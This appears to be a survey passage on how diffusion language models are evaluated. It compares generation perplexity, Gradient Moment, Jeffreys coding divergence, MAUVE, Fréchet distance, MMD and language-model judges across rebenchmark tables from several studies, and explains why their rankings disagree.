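Franca and Tong used their word-list generators to show that incoherent text can easily get a good generation perplexity. They also rescored published models with six distributional metrics. These were MAUVE, Fréchet distance, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), energy distance and two less familiar metrics.

Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Tokens*, proposed the Gradient Moment. During training, each text pushes a language model's parameters in the direction that would make that text more probable. This direction is the gradient of the text's log-probability. Once training on a distribution has converged, the pushes from its texts cancel out on average. If generated texts still push the parameters somewhere, they must differ from the training texts. The reference model R, here GPT-2, may not fit the human sample perfectly, so the metric subtracts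 the average push from human text:

GM = ‖E ∇ log R(y) − E ∇ log R(x)‖²

Here y is a generated text and x a human one. Suppose human text contains only the tokens A and B, 60 percent of them A, and R assigns A a probability of 0.6. If R's single parameter is its log-odds of A, the gradient is 0.4 for an A and −0.6 for a B, which averages to 0 over human text. A generator that always writes A has an average gradient of 0.4 and a Gradient Moment of 0.16. Its generation perplexity is 1.67, compared with 1.96 for human text. Lower is better on both metrics, so this collapsed generator ranks above human text on perplexity but below it on Gradient Moment.

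Hoogeboom and colleagues saw the same disagreement in a diffusion model compressed to write 1,024 tokens in four steps. Its perplexity was 20.3, better than the original model's 22.5 with 256 steps, but its Gradient Moment was worse, at 0.820 compared with 0.275. A Gradient Moment of zero doesn't prove that two distributions are identical, because the metric compares only averages. In the example, a generator that writes all its A's first and then all its B's would also score 0 if it used them in the right proportion.

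### Jeffreys coding divergence

Franca and Tong designed Jeffreys coding divergence, or JCD, to work without a neural encoder. It relies on compression, since a code tuned to one kind of text wastes bits on another. They fit one compressor to 512 human texts and another to 512 generated texts, freeze both, and use each to encode texts that neither has seen. This gives two measurements in bits per byte:

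- coverage: the extra bits that human text needs under the compressor fitted to generated text
- fidelity: the extra bits that generated text needs under the compressor fitted to human text

JCD is the average of coverage and fidelity. Coverage estimates KL(P‖Q), which measures Type II error, and fidelity estimates KL(Q‖P), which measures Type I error. Both stay finite because the compressors never assign zero probability to anything.

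For the diffusion model ELF-M, fidelity was 0.050 and coverage was 0.181, which suggests realistic text with too little variety. Plaid's scores were more balanced, at 0.075 and 0.085. But JCD's compressor predicts each bit from at most the previous 20 bits, or two to three letters, so it measures spelling and letter patterns and can't detect whether a paragraph makes sense.

### The 2026 rebenchmark

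For OpenWebText, Franca and Tong compared eleven diffusion and related models with a left-to-right transformer. Each model supplied 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens, mostly generated with its developers' code and recommended settings. Fréchet distance used GPT-2 Large embeddings, MMD compared sequences of three to five characters, and energy distance used handcrafted features of how texts mention entities and connect ideas. Higher is better for MAUVE, and lower is better for everything else:

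| Model | Mean rank | Generation perplexity | MAUVE | Fréchet | Energy | MMD | JCD | GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 2.58 | 35.3 | 0.925 | 372.2 | 0.411 | 0.047 | 0.113 | 6.1 |
| RePlaid | 2.83 | 70.6 | 0.871 | 368.8 | 0.393 | 0.033 | 0.136 | 9.6 |
| Plaid | 4.00 | 20.7 | 0.896 | 396.9 | 0.433 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 1.7 |
| MDLM | 5.08 | 110.5 | 0.827 | 372.2 | 0.810 | 0.050 | 0.117 | 10.7 |
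| LangFlow | 5.17 | 37.0 | 0.818 | 371.9 | 0.213 | 0.098 | 0.179 | 9.9 |
| SEDD | 5.33 | 110.0 | 0.780 | 371.8 | 0.844 | 0.049 | 0.119 | 11.0 |
| ELF-M | 5.67 | 22.0 | 0.862 | 384.0 | 0.859 | 0.118 | 0.115 | 7.6 |
| Duo | 6.00 | 90.8 | 0.609 | 371.5 | 0.790 | 0.083 | 0.140 | 14.1 |
| SDTT teacher | 8.33 | 54.4 | 0.587 | 380.2 | 1.358 | 0.148 | 0.159 | 12.7 |
| FLM | 10.17 | 62.8 | 0.396 | 402.7 | 1.735 | 0.182 | 0.209 | 21.1 |
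| FMLM | 11.50 | 45.1 | 0.343 | 409.1 | 2.473 | 0.257 | 0.260 | 31.4 |
| CoBit-M | 12.00 | 19.3 | 0.307 | 716.3 | 2.393 | 0.341 | 0.456 | 19.3 |

CoBit-M has the lowest generation perplexity but the worst mean rank across the six distributional metrics, while RePlaid is ninth of twelve on perplexity and second on mean rank. The best scores on the distributional metrics are split among the left-to-right model, Plaid, LangFlow and RePlaid. On LM1B, the corpus of shuffled news sentences, Duo is best on MAUVE, Fréchet and energy distance, MDLM on Gradient Moment, RDLM on JCD and LangFlow on MMD. LangFlow's MAUVE score on LM1B is 0.009, barely above the minimum.

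Some of these ranks mean little, because five models other than RePlaid have Fréchet distances between 371.5 and 372.2. GPT-2 Large embeddings have 1,280 dimensions, and 1,024 texts are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size, so much of each distance is probably sampling bias. The human sample in the published table has a distance of exactly zero, apparently because it was compared with itself, so the table can't be used to estimate the bias.

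MMD and Fréchet distance also fail a test that Franca and Tong recommend, that a metric should rank the training-free generators last. On MMD, Mirror, which writes random common words and then repeats them, beats FMLM and CoBit-M on OpenWebText and seven of nine trained configurations on LM1B. On Fréchet distance, Mirror and the phrase bank both beat CoBit-M. The other four metrics pass, though JCD puts Mirror (0.479) only slightly behind CoBit-M (0.456).

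### More steps, lower perplexity, greater distance

Adding refinement steps to a diffusion model increases the computation used for each text. For CoBit-M and ELF-B, another version of ELF, more steps lowered the generation perplexity but increased the energy distance from human text. This happened with CoBit-M because its texts became more like each other, with a Self-BLEU of 0.545 at 256 steps compared with 0.050 for human text. With ELF-B, it happened because each text became more repetitive, which lowered the unigram entropy.

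The choice of sampler can also make metrics disagree. In *SOL*, a partly greedy sampler reduced the perplexity of a compressed version of Duo from 62.3 to 46.5, but increased its distance from human text with all three encoders tested.

### Language models and people as judges

Franca and Tong also had four language models (Nemotron-3-Ultra, DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 Nano and MiniMax-M3) compare pairs of complete texts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could choose either text, call both good or call both bad. Franca and Tong converted these choices into Elo ratings, which use the same curve as a Bradley–Terry model, with a difference of 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one.

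The judges differed in how often they chose a winner. MiniMax-M3 returned a tie in 93 percent of comparisons, nearly always because it rated both texts bad, so its ratings are close to useless. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano each returned a tie in 58 percent of comparisons, and Nemotron in 22 percent. Nemotron ranked all four training-free generators at the bottom, but ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models.

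Nine people then judged the trained models and real text, choosing the more fluent, natural and coherent of two 35-word openings. Over 300 comparisons, ELF-M rated highest with 1,628 points and Plaid second with 1,594, both above real text at 1,555. This is very weak evidence that either model writes better than people. ELF-M's 73-point lead over real text corresponds to winning 60 percent of comparisons, and the 300 comparisons were spread over 78 possible pairs of sources, or about four per pair. By a rough calculation, chance alone would move each rating by about 50 points. Thirty-five words are also too few to show whether a text stays on its subject. Nemotron rated whole texts, and its ratings imply that real text would beat Plaid 95 percent of the time.

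The study can support broad groupings, but it can't establish the order of models ranked next to each other. SEDD, at 1,349, and MDLM, at 1,406, are far enough below the top two that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Across the twelve trained models, Nemotron's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the human ones, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.90. Franca and Tong cite this agreement in support of using language models as judges, and prefer them to generation perplexity because they assess quality directly instead of through probability. But their published figures give almost the same correlation for perplexity:

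| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.67 |
| Generation perplexity | 0.66 |
| Gradient Moment | 0.52 |
| MAUVE | 0.39 |
| Mean rank on six distributional metrics | 0.20 |

This study gives no reason to prefer Nemotron to perplexity for ordinary trained models, though Nemotron has the advantage of rejecting word lists. The low correlations for distributional metrics are weak evidence against them, because a person who reads two short openings can't notice that a model keeps producing similar texts.

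No judge of single texts can notice this, however capable. If s(x) is the score that a judge gives to text x, a generator's average score is

Σ Q(x) s(x) ≤ max s(x)

A generator that always outputs the text the judge scores highest therefore gets the best possible score. The same is true of generation perplexity, where s(x) is the scorer's log-probability. The argument also applies to pairwise comparisons against fixed opponents, and to human judges as much as to language models.

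### A conflicting table from the CHORD study

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-2 with four diffusion and related models on OpenWebText, using ten sets of 500 texts of 512 tokens. They scored them with CHORD, their metric based on a large encoder prompted to consider coherence, and had the same Qwen model rate each text's coherence from 0 to 10. Two people, who didn't know the sources, also compared ten shorter texts from each model with human text. Lower is better for CHORD:

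| Source | CHORD | MAUVE | Generation perplexity | Qwen's rating | People preferred human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.17 | 0.95 | 18.9 | 3.96 | |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.8 | 0.77 | 6.7 | 2.02 | 45% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 28.4 | 0.81 | 10.1 | 1.67 | 50% |
| ELF-L | 51.2 | 0.09 | 23.2 | 1.08 | 80% |
| LangFlow | 52.6 | 0.65 | 19.0 | 0.52 | 95% |
| SEDD | 57.1 | 0.89 | 69.2 | 0.85 | 80% |
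| MDLM | 58.0 | 0.87 | 73.9 | 0.83 | 100% |

MAUVE ranks SEDD and MDLM above both GPT-2 models, while CHORD, Qwen's ratings and the human judges all favour GPT-2. The judges' preference for GPT-2 is clear even though the human study is small. They preferred human text to GPT-2 text by 15 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −20 to 47.5) and to text from the other four models by 80 points (64 to 94). The order within each group is uncertain, and Qwen's ratings put LangFlow last, while CHORD puts it ahead of SEDD and MDLM.

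The comparison doesn't show that left-to-right models are better in general. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, while SEDD and MDLM have 170 million each. The GPT-2 models also used nucleus sampling.

### Why the two studies disagree

In Franca and Tong's results, MAUVE ranks a left-to-right model first, ahead of SEDD and MDLM. In Liu and colleagues' results, it ranks two left-to-right models behind both diffusion models. Both studies computed MAUVE from GPT-2 Large embeddings of up to 512 tokens, so the reversal can't be due to the encoder.

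Text length is also unlikely to be the cause. When Liu and colleagues truncated the texts at five limits from 128 to 1,024 tokens, MAUVE ranked SEDD and MDLM above both GPT-2 models every time.

Sample size matters more, but probably not enough to explain the different rankings. Franca and Tong recomputed MAUVE with 128 texts per model instead of 1,024. On OpenWebText, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, and Duo ranked fourth with 128 texts but eighth with 1,024. On LM1B, the rankings hardly changed. Across sets of 500 texts, the scores of GPT-2 Large and SEDD had standard deviations of only 0.04 and 0.02, smaller than the 0.12 gap between the two models' scores.

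The most likely explanation is the choice of left-to-right baseline. Franca and Tong's model learned from OpenWebText itself, and its text, with a perplexity of 35.3, is less predictable than human text. GPT-2 with nucleus sampling produced much more predictable text, although GPT-2 Large was also the scorer and probably makes its own text look more predictable than it is. MAUVE may be penalising this predictability, as with contrastive search.

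A smaller experiment supports this explanation, but in it MAUVE also wrongly scored machine text above human text. GPT-2 Medium continued human openings of 128 tokens. Its continuations scored 0.80 on MAUVE with nucleus sampling and 0.94 at a temperature of 1.6, which makes the text more random. Human continuations scored 0.92. Each score used only 80 continuations, far below the recommended minimum. CHORD ranked human text first, nucleus sampling second and the higher temperature third.

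Models with the same name also produced different text in the two studies. LangFlow had a perplexity of 37.0 and a MAUVE score of 0.818 in one study, and 19.0 and 0.65 in the other, which used 500 texts. Smaller samples tend to raise MAUVE scores, so the smaller sample can't explain LangFlow's lower score. One study used the medium version of SEDD and the other used the small version.

The encoder is probably the main reason MAUVE and CHORD disagree on the same texts. Franca and Tong combined five encoders with four distances. When the encoder stayed fixed, the rankings from different distances correlated at 0.92 or more, but changing the encoder could move ELF-M from second place to ninth. The correlations are high partly because the four training-free generators are easy to rank, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with planted errors.

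### A profile of several metrics

Franca and Tong recommend reporting two groups of measurements. The first group assesses the quality of individual texts, using ratings by a language model such as Nemotron, unigram entropy to detect repetition within texts, and position-wise entropy to detect repetition between them. The second group assesses similarity to human text, using Gradient Moment, MAUVE, energy distance and JCD, which represent texts in very different ways. Franca and Tong also ask researchers to report results for several numbers of refinement steps and to document the numerical precision of their sampler.

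Position-wise entropy would catch some subtle failures. For example, Jiang and colleagues made 512 different texts from one article by changing only names and numbers. Since 986 of the 1,024 positions never vary, the position-wise entropy can't exceed about 0.23 nats. Position-wise entropy doesn't catch Mirror, so the profile relies on the distributional metrics to catch it.

Jiang and colleagues propose a similar benchmark, which compares collections of texts with a kernel distance and checks them separately for repetition, coverage and validity. It also adds a useful baseline, the distance between sets of human texts, so researchers can see how large a difference sampling alone produces.

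A profile of scores on several metrics shows when a model, such as CoBit-M, has a high rating from Nemotron but poor distributional scores. It doesn't always show which model is better overall. Plaid scores better than the left-to-right transformer on Gradient Moment, JCD and Nemotron's rating, but the transformer scores better on MAUVE and, narrowly, on energy distance.
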